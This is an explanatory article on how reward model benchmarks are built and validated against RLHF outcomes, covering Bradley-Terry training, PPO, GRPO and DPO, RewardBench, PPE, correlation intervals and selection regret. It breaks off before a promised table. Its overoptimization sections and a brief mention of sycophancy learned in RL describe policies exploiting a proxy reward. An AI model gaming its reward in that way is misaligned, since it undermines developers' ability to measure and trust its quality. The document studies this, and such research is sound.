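# Designing reward model benchmarks that predict the results of reinforcement learning

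## How reward models are used and how benchmarks score them

A reward model scores responses to prompts, standing in for human judgement while a language model is trained. Developers use reward models because a training run produces far more responses than people can read, and because it is hard to express what makes an answer helpful as a rule a program could apply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the technique that made them common, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring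 answers more likely. The language model in this last step is called the policy.

A reward model benchmark tests a reward model on its own, without using it to train a policy. It contains prompts and responses whose relative quality is already known, and it measures how often the reward model gives the better response the highest score. People choosing a reward model for training want a higher benchmark score to mean a better final policy, but it often doesn't. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) found that, among leading reward models, scores on the best-known benchmark of the time correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting policies.

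### Training on preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better (chosen) response and a worse (rejected) one. Human annotators or other language models choose between the responses. Sometimes they give more detailed judgments. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and other projects collect grades from 1 to 5. As Lambert notes, developers mostly reduce these judgments to chosen and rejected responses, which discards how much better one response was than the other.

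To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links that number to preferences. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response. The probability that a judge picks the chosen one is then

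$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the update would push the two scores much harder towards the right order.

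The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the result, and that constant could be 10 for one prompt and −3 for the next. So a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and training doesn't guarantee that a response scoring 2.0 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1.0 on another.

### Other sources of reward in 2026

Reward models that output a single number are now used alongside other sources of reward. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) call these models discriminative and distinguish them from generative reward models, which are language models that read the responses and write a judgement as text. RL needs a number, so developers have to derive one from the judgement. In a common method described in *RRC* (2026), the generative model compares each new response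 with a reference response from the same policy, and the probability it assigns to the new one being better becomes the reward.

Rubrics break the judgement into smaller questions. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a list of weighted yes/no criteria for the prompt, a judge checks the response against each, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and last criteria gets 4/6, or 0.67. Rubrics are most appealing for tasks without a single right answer, where one overall score can be unreliable, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge that checks the criteria.

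For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically, against a known solution or with unit tests, instead of using a learned reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify. Recent large training efforts combine the two. Researchers studying benchmarks can also use automatic checks to supply the golden reward, which an experiment treats as the truth.

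### From scores to a better policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which improves responses without training the policy. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the responses kept this way, a procedure called rejection sampling.

RL algorithms use the scores to change the policy directly. At each step, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores these on-policy responses (responses sampled from the policy in training). The algorithm then makes each response more or less likely based on its advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

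Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The advantage $A$ is the outcome minus the prediction. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\rho$ as the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, PPO maximises

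$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more likely than before. Many set-ups also penalize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of its starting point, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

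Two relatives of PPO drop the critic and compare responses to the same prompt with each other. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each score the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the group average and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The four scores above give these results:

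| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −1.17 |

If every gap between the scores doubled, the RLOO advantages would double but the GRPO advantages would not change. Best-of-n sampling would return the same response either way. A flaw in a reward model can therefore matter a great deal under one method and very little under another. The choice of algorithm is also unsettled. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that even plain REINFORCE, the older algorithm that RLOO builds on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across its datasets and models.

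Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses and needs no scores during training. It raises the policy's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ replacing the reward model's score, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps it close to the reference. A reward model can still be used to label the pairs before training, as Frick and colleagues did with nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained one policy per reward model,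 keeping the rest of the pipeline identical. This setup uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses, and the reward model never has to score what the policy writes after training has begun to change it.

### Overoptimization

Under PPO the reward model does have to score those later responses, and a reward model that looks sound can fail on them. Overoptimization means the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

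Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the golden reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each, once by best-of-n sampling and once by PPO. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the golden reward rose at first, peaked and then fell.

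For best-of-n sampling, the gain in golden reward follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For PPO, the gain follows $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gain peaked at a larger $d$.

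Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and optimisation will keep lengthening answers past the point where it helps. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, however they reached that loss. This is mildly encouraging for predicting training results from a fixed set of pairs, though these pairs came from the same policy setting as the test.

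The golden reward in this experiment was a model, but the pattern also appears with human preferences. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment that split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The pattern also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to policies trained without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the golden reward, and found that the formula described those policies well.

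### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench

Most benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one or ones. For $N$ preference pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A chosen response that wins by 2.0 to 0.5 counts exactly as much as one that wins by 0.51 to 0.50. Random scores give 50% on pairs, and 25% when a chosen response has to beat three rejected ones, as in the successor benchmark RewardBench 2.

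The original RewardBench set the pattern. Until then developers had mostly tested reward models on leftover portions of their own preference data, where, by the account of Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, disagreement among annotators caps accuracy at 60 to 70%. They looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The benchmark has 2,985 of these in four sections:

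- Chat (358 pairs) covers ordinary requests, some of them very easy, such as an answer by GPT-4 Turbo against one by Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.
- Chat Hard (456) includes rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) tests for refusal of dangerous requests, and also for answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against code with bugs, and reference solutions in mathematics against wrong ones.

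A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds about 17,200 pairs from older preference data and counts for half as much as the others because of its noise. Within most sections every pair has equal weight. In Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally although there are more than twice as many code pairs. The top model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets, which makes

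$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0.$$

The runner-up scored 85.7, doing slightly better than ArmoRM on Chat and 11 points worse on Chat Hard. The final score depends on the weights as well as the models. Lambert and colleagues chose the weights to balance skills and did not fit them to the results of RL training.

### Four sets of prompts

Discussions of reward model benchmarks involve four sets of prompts, and terms like "training set" and "test set" can refer to more than one of them. The experiment by Frick and colleagues uses all four. Much of its material comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

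| Set | Purpose | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model training prompts | Preference pairs on these prompts train the reward model | Whatever the developers of the nine reward models had used |
| Evaluation set | The reward model's benchmark score comes from these prompts and their responses | 16,038 pairs with human votes, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each and automatic correctness checks |
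| RL training prompts | The policy answers these during training, and the reward model scores the answers | 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and MATH |
| RL test set | The policy's final performance comes from these | Whatever visitors to Chatbot Arena typed over six days in September 2024 |

(The training method was DPO, so the third set supplied the prompts for the labelled pairs.)

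If the evaluation set shares prompts with the reward model's training data, the benchmark score may reflect memorization. If it shares prompts with the RL test set, the benchmark can appear to predict policy performance in general when it only predicts performance on those prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, attribute this second problem to most earlier benchmarks, which took their prompts from tests already widely used to evaluate policies.

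### Why a cheap score has to stand in

To find out whether a benchmark predicts training results, researchers train one policy with each of several reward models, then compute the correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their policies' results on the RL test set. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only how well the benchmark orders the reward models. The square of Pearson's correlation, r², is the share of the variation in policy results explained by a straight-line fit on the benchmark scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, which corresponds to an r² of 0.59 and leaves about two fifths of the variation unexplained.

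Such a correlation matters because full training runs are expensive. Evaluating a reward model on the four main sections of RewardBench takes 5,970 scores, two for each pair. To test one reward model through full training, Frick and colleagues had it score 128,000 responses, trained a new policy on the results, and collected about 2,000 public votes involving that policy. They say they stopped at nine reward models because the process is "prohibitively expensive", even though they used DPO, which doesn't require the repeated sampling and scoring that PPO does. A team developing a reward model may have dozens of candidate versions but can afford full training for a handful at most, so it usually chooses which ones to test this way by their benchmark scores.

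## How to test whether a benchmark predicts RL results

Testing a benchmark against trained policies requires a way to measure how good each policy is. In three experiments from 2024 and 2025, one team used another reward model, one used the answer key to a mathematics test, and one used the judgments of visitors to Chatbot Arena. The correlations they found between existing benchmarks and policy quality ranged from moderately positive to negative. Much of that disagreement comes from how each team set up the test.

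### Another reward model as the judge

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pool of about 105,000 preference pairs. They varied only the labels, swapping chosen and rejected on a different share of the pairs for each model. Pairs swapped at a lower share were also swapped at every higher share, so a model with 5% of its labels swapped and one with 15% swapped would have training labels that differ on 10% of the pairs.

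Each of the ten models then served as the golden reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 ordered pairs. The order matters because training a policy on model A and scoring it with model B is a different test from the reverse.

The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct again. Wen and colleagues optimised it against every reward model, once by best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. All prompts came from RewardBench (2,733 after deduplication), so the evaluation set and the RL test set had the same prompts. Best-of-n sampling alone took about 35 million scored responses.

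The quantity they wanted to predict was policy regret, the true performance lost by training on an imperfect reward model. In its ideal form,

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average golden reward of policy $\pi$'s responses, and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. A regret of 0 means that no policy within reach does better. Nobody can search all those policies, so Wen and colleagues replaced the ideal policy with one they could train, and called the result the normalised drop ratio:

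$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the reward model under test, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on the golden reward with identical settings. Suppose the starting policy's average golden reward is 1.0, training on the golden reward raises this average to 3.0, and training on the tested reward model raises it to 2.5. The ratio is then (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75.

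Despite its name, the normalised drop ratio is the share of the golden gain that the policy kept, so a high value is good. A useless reward model gets 0 and a harmful one gets a negative value. Values can exceed 1 because training on the golden reward doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. So where the paper describes accuracy as positively related to regret, more accurate reward models kept more of the gain.

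On RewardBench's prompts and responses, the Spearman correlation between ranking accuracy and this ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues tried to beat these baselines with redesigned evaluation sets. They expected the weaker correlation for PPO because best-of-n sampling is a more local and stable form of optimisation. Under both methods, reward models with nearly equal accuracy produced policies that achieved quite different shares of the gain.

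Even 0.610 probably overstates how well RewardBench predicts RL results when developers use it. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the golden reward model. The published accuracies are symmetrical, so model A judged by model B scores the same as B judged by A, which wouldn't happen if accuracy were measured against RewardBench's own labels. The same golden reward model therefore supplied the benchmark's labels and scored the policy. When developers use RewardBench, the labels come from one source and the policy is eventually judged by another, its users.

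Random label flips are also a fairly mild fault, because they make a reward model noisier without teaching it, for example, to prefer long answers. Wen and colleagues tried two other ways of producing imperfect reward models, but only with best-of-n. They varied the base model, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and separately trained a series of reward models, each on a larger share of the training data than the last. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for the models that differed in training data. They suggest this may be because those models were so similar to begin with.

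### Correct answers as the judge

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 public reward models instead of making their own. Nine score a whole response, and the other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They worked in mathematics, where an answer key can be used to determine which response is better, which removes disagreement among annotators.

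For each problem in MATH500, a standard set of 500 high-school problems, they sampled 1,024 solutions from a policy. They then let each reward model pick its favourite from the first few, from more, and finally from all of them, and recorded how often the pick was correct. More candidates mean stronger optimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 5.93 at n = 1,024. To each set of results they fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, $x(\alpha - \beta x)$, with $x$ as the square root of the KL divergence. The degree of overoptimization is the area between two such curves, relative to the area under the better one:

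$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f$ is the curve for the golden reward, $g$ is the curve for the reward model under test, and $k$ is the end of the range. Kim and colleagues computed γ with two golden rewards, the answer key and the strongest of the 14 reward models. The figures below use the answer key.

Take $f(x) = x(0.30 - 0.05x)$ and $g(x) = x(0.20 - 0.08x)$, with $k = 2$. The area under $f$ is $0.600 - 0.133 = 0.467$ and the area under $g$ is $0.400 - 0.213 = 0.187$, so

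$$\gamma = \frac{0.467 - 0.187}{0.467} = 0.60.$$

The reward model kept 40% of the available gain, averaged over the course of optimisation. As long as $g$ stays below $f$, γ is one minus that share. It is therefore similar to the normalised drop ratio, except that a higher γ is worse.

γ is a little less specific than its name suggests. In the example, $g$ peaks at $x = 1.25$ and then declines, which is overoptimization in the usual sense, but a reward model with the straight line $g(x) = 0.093x$ would also get a γ of 0.60 without any decline. A low γ is a good sign either way. A high γ could mean that strong optimization against the reward model makes the policy worse, or just that the reward model was never much use. The worst of the 14 reward models, a small OpenAssistant model, scored 0.99 with one policy and 1.02 with the other, so it gained essentially nothing from 1,024 tries.

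How well does γ track results? Kim and colleagues report an r² above 0.7 for PPO and higher values for best-of-n. Their per-model figures give these values:

| Policy | Outcome | Reward models | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Best-of-64 on MATH500 | 14 | 0.99 |
| MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Best-of-64 on Gaokao-math | 14 | 0.89 |
| MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | PPO, tested on MATH500 | 10 | 0.75 |
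| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO, tested on MATH500 | 9 | 0.82 |

The 0.99 is close to circular because it compares best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 solutions to best-of-n sampling with 64, for the same policy on the same problems. Gaokao-math, 390 translated questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, is a fairer test because the problems are new. For RL, the PPO rows matter most, and they are encouraging because γ comes entirely from responses the policy gave before any training.

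The PPO results are also limited. Kim and colleagues left some reward models out of the PPO runs because of computing costs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they left out all five process reward models because they struggled to get that policy to write solutions in clearly separated steps. Two of those five were the strongest of all the reward models under best-of-n sampling. The PPO results for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B range only from 26.0% to 30.2% correct. On 500 problems, a score near 28% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or about half that range. Giving every policy the same problems cancels some of that noise, but the rest may still be large compared with the differences between policies.

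Computing γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scores, which is too many for a routine benchmark. Kim and colleagues use γ as a reference for comparing 16 designs that need less compute, and they warn against tuning a benchmark until it matches γ perfectly.

### Human votes as the judge

Frick and colleagues validated their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), against the outcome that chat developers care about most, users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They entered their nine DPO-trained policies and three unmodified Llama models and collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pairing. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to get Arena scores. The table lists these scores beside each reward model's accuracy on PPE's human preference pairs.

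| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human preferences | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *None (policy before training)* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
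| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the model they started from. The intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that these reward models brought no improvement than that they did harm. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart. On Chatbot Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes.

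The uncertainty in the scores also limits how well any benchmark could have predicted the order of the policies. Only 4 points separate the bottom four, and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The votes show that a leading group did better than a trailing group but show little about the order within either, so a benchmark that matched the full order exactly would have done so partly by luck.

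The negative correlation between RewardBench scores and these Arena results is compatible with the clear positive one that Wen and colleagues found on RewardBench's material. The labels differed, and the nine reward models covered only a narrow range, because Frick and colleagues deliberately selected high performers on RewardBench, which they reasoned would be the hardest to tell apart. Among such models, small differences in score are a poor guide to overall quality and may reflect how closely a developer had worked towards the benchmark. Including some poor reward models would probably have raised the correlation.

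Later evidence fits this reading. Malik and colleagues concluded that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF runs with reward models of several sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a benchmark for chat models. In the same runs, the choice of reward model changed results on coding benchmarks by less than 1%. When results vary this little, a low correlation with them doesn't show that a reward model benchmark is flawed, because there is little difference to predict.

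The correlation between benchmark scores and RL results depends on which reward models it is computed over. A developer choosing among the current leaders should look for a correlation computed over leading models, while someone screening a varied set of models they trained themselves can rely more on one computed over a wide range.

### How uncertain the correlations are

PPE's headline correlation of 0.77 comes from nine reward models. The standard way to put an interval around it is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

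$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.77}{0.23} = 1.020.$$

The standard error of $z$ depends only on the number of reward models, $n$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.408.$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is $1.020 \pm 1.96 \times 0.408$, or 0.220 to 1.820. Converting back with $r = \tanh z$ gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95, so the benchmark may explain anywhere from 5% to 90% of the variation in policy results. With the same observed correlation, Frick and colleagues would have needed 21 reward models to raise the lower end of the interval for r to 0.5, and 39 to raise it to 0.6. For Kim and colleagues' PPO result, which had an r² of 0.75 with ten reward models, the same calculation gives an interval for r² of 0.27 to 0.94.

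Fisher's formula assumes independent data points, but reward models often aren't independent. For example, three developers each supplied two of PPE's nine reward models. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71, but it falls to 0.55 without Athene-RM-70B and to 0.28 without either Athene model. The result therefore depends heavily on one family of reward models, which ranked highest on both measures. Four of PPE's authors also worked on the Athene models, so repeating the experiment with reward models from other developers would be especially useful.

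Trying many metrics also makes it more likely that one will correlate with the outcome by chance. On the human preference data alone, Frick and colleagues correlated seven metrics in each of seven prompt categories with the same nine outcomes, and plain accuracy did best overall. A metric unrelated to the outcome would reach a correlation of 0.77 or more over nine reward models a little under 1% of the time. Over 49 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such correlation is about 30%. The 49 correlations here overlap a great deal, so the chance is lower, but the highest of many correlations will still tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

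Recomputing the correlation with each model left out in turn takes little work and can expose problems that a confidence interval doesn't show. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlated existing benchmark scores with the harmful behaviour that various language models learned in RL. In one environment, the correlation with a measure of sycophancy had a 95% bootstrap interval of −0.76 to −0.36, but removing a single model could eliminate the correlation or even reverse it. The bootstrap resampled the training seeds within each model and kept the set of models fixed, so the interval reflected variation between training runs but not uncertainty from the choice of models.

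Wen and colleagues' error bars have a similar gap. For most of their comparisons, they redrew the responses in the evaluation set 64 times and reported the spread. They used the same ten reward models each time, so the spread doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of reward models.

The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are not 90 independent data points. Accuracy is the same whichever model in a pair is the golden reward, so the pairs contain only 45 distinct accuracy values. Under PPO, the 90 outcomes come from ten trained policies, each judged by all the reward models. Each reward model appears in 18 pairs, nine times as the golden reward and nine times as the substitute, so one unlucky PPO run would distort a fifth of the data.

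The PPO baseline of 0.610 has an interval of about 0.46 to 0.73 if we treat the pairs as independent, and −0.03 to 0.90 if we treat the ten reward models as the sample. Both intervals are rough, because Fisher's formula is meant for Pearson's correlation. The right interval is presumably somewhere in between, and a bootstrap that resampled whole reward models, together with every pair they appear in, would give a better estimate. The correlation also seems unstable, since Wen and colleagues report 0.484 in an appendix for the same reward models under PPO with no KL penalty. They don't explain the difference.

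All this makes it very hard to show that one benchmark predicts better than another. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogue, had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, correspond to nine reward models. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with nine models the difference between the correlations is tiny. Swapping two adjacent models in a benchmark's ranking can raise its correlation from 0.633 to 0.700 if those models are four places apart in the best-of-n ranking. Both benchmarks ranked the same reward models, so the right test resamples those models and computes the difference between the two correlations each time.

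### Selection regret

Correlation also answers a slightly different question from the one developers have. They rarely need the whole ranking. They need to know how much they'd lose by training on whichever reward model scores highest. If reward model $i$ has benchmark score $s_i$ and its policy performs at level $P_i$, that loss is

$$\text{selection regret} = \max_i P_i - P_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i s_i.$$

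Policy regret compares training on an imperfect reward model with training on the golden reward, while selection regret compares it with training on the best reward model available. A benchmark can have low selection regret despite a low correlation if it misorders the weaker reward models but still ranks the best one first. It may also rank almost every reward model correctly and misplace the best one, which can lead to a poor choice even though the correlation is high.

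This example uses Kim and colleagues' figures. One of their 16 designs copies the mathematics part of RewardBench, which pairs a human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4. ArmoRM scored highest on it, at 98.7%. Another design uses three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem, taken from various models. The top scorer on that design was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a process reward model, or InternLM2-7B-Reward where the process reward models were missing. The table compares each design's selection regret on MATH500, in percentage points, with the average regret of a random pick.

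| Policy and method | Best result | RewardBench design | Six-response design | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, best-of-64 | 56.2 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-64 | 55.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, PPO | 30.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PPO | 29.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In three of the four rows, choosing a reward model by the RewardBench design was worse than choosing one at random. For PPO with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the correlation was also much lower for the RewardBench design (0.06, against 0.91 for the other), but regret also measures the size of the loss. A poor choice lowered the score by about 20 points under best-of-n and by at most 3 under PPO, where the reward models made less difference. Given the noise in a 500-problem test, the regrets of 0.8 and 0.5 in the PPO rows are indistinguishable from zero.

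Regret can be large even when benchmark scores are nearly tied. Athene-RM-70B has the highest accuracy on PPE and produced the best policy, so choosing by accuracy gives zero regret. But if a team couldn't use the Athene models, choosing by accuracy would lead it to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is 0.3 percentage points ahead of InternLM2-7B-Reward. The policy trained with Skywork scored 1176, no better than the model before RL, while the one trained with InternLM2 scored 1204.

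Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *R-Align*, using generative reward models. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, with RRM-32B ahead on two, including RewardBench 2 (88.5% to 87.9%). Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. When two reward models score this close together, a developer should treat the benchmark result as a tie.

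Some studies now report a measure of this kind. Wen and colleagues found the rank of the most accurate reward model's policy among the nine policies, took the reciprocal, and averaged it over the ten golden rewards. A perfect benchmark would score 1, and a random pick would average about 0.31. RewardBench accuracy scored 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO. These scores are easy to compare across experiments, but they don't show whether the second-best policy achieved nearly all of the best policy's gain or only half of it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) judge reward model metrics by both correlation and regret.

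A regret figure depends on one choice of reward model, so it is even noisier than a correlation. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over several starting policies, or by recording the regret within each of many random subsets of the reward models. They can also measure regret for the number of full training runs a team can do. A team that can do three will train on the three highest-scoring reward models and keep the best policy, so its regret is the gap between the best of those three policies and the best overall. For PPO with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a shortlist of three lowers the regret of the RewardBench design from 3.0 points to 1.4. With the six-response design, a shortlist of two is enough to include the best reward model.

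## Matching the prompts to the RL test set

Reward models have uneven strengths, so the mix of prompts in an evaluation set can determine which one scores highest. While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from one starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two public collections of preference data. The table shows the best accuracy for each collection, in percent. Factuality tests whether a reward model detects factual errors, and Focus tests whether it detects that a response answers a slightly different question.

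| Preference data | Average over six domains | Factuality | Focus | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 88.0 |

The Skywork-trained model leads by 3 points on average but trails by 11 on factuality, so it is probably the wrong choice for a policy that will mostly answer factual questions.

One remedy is to weight each domain by its share of the RL test set:

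$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \sum_c w_c\, a_c,$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy in domain $c$ and $w_c$ is that domain's share of the RL test prompts. If the RL test set held only factual questions and general requests like those in Focus, the Tulu-trained model would come out ahead once factual questions made up more than 66% of it.

Weighting can make most of the score depend on a domain with few prompts. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts for precise instruction following, so an accuracy of 40% there has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Weighting also depends on the assumption that accuracy on one kind of prompt predicts the policy's results on that kind, which isn't always true.

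### Accuracy and regret by category

Wen and colleagues tested this assumption by splitting RewardBench's prompts into five categories. For each category, they measured the reward models' accuracy on newly sampled responses and how much of the golden gain the policies kept. They then correlated the accuracy in each category with the outcome in every category. In the table, rows show the category used to test the policy, and columns show the category used to measure accuracy. Same-category correlations are in bold.

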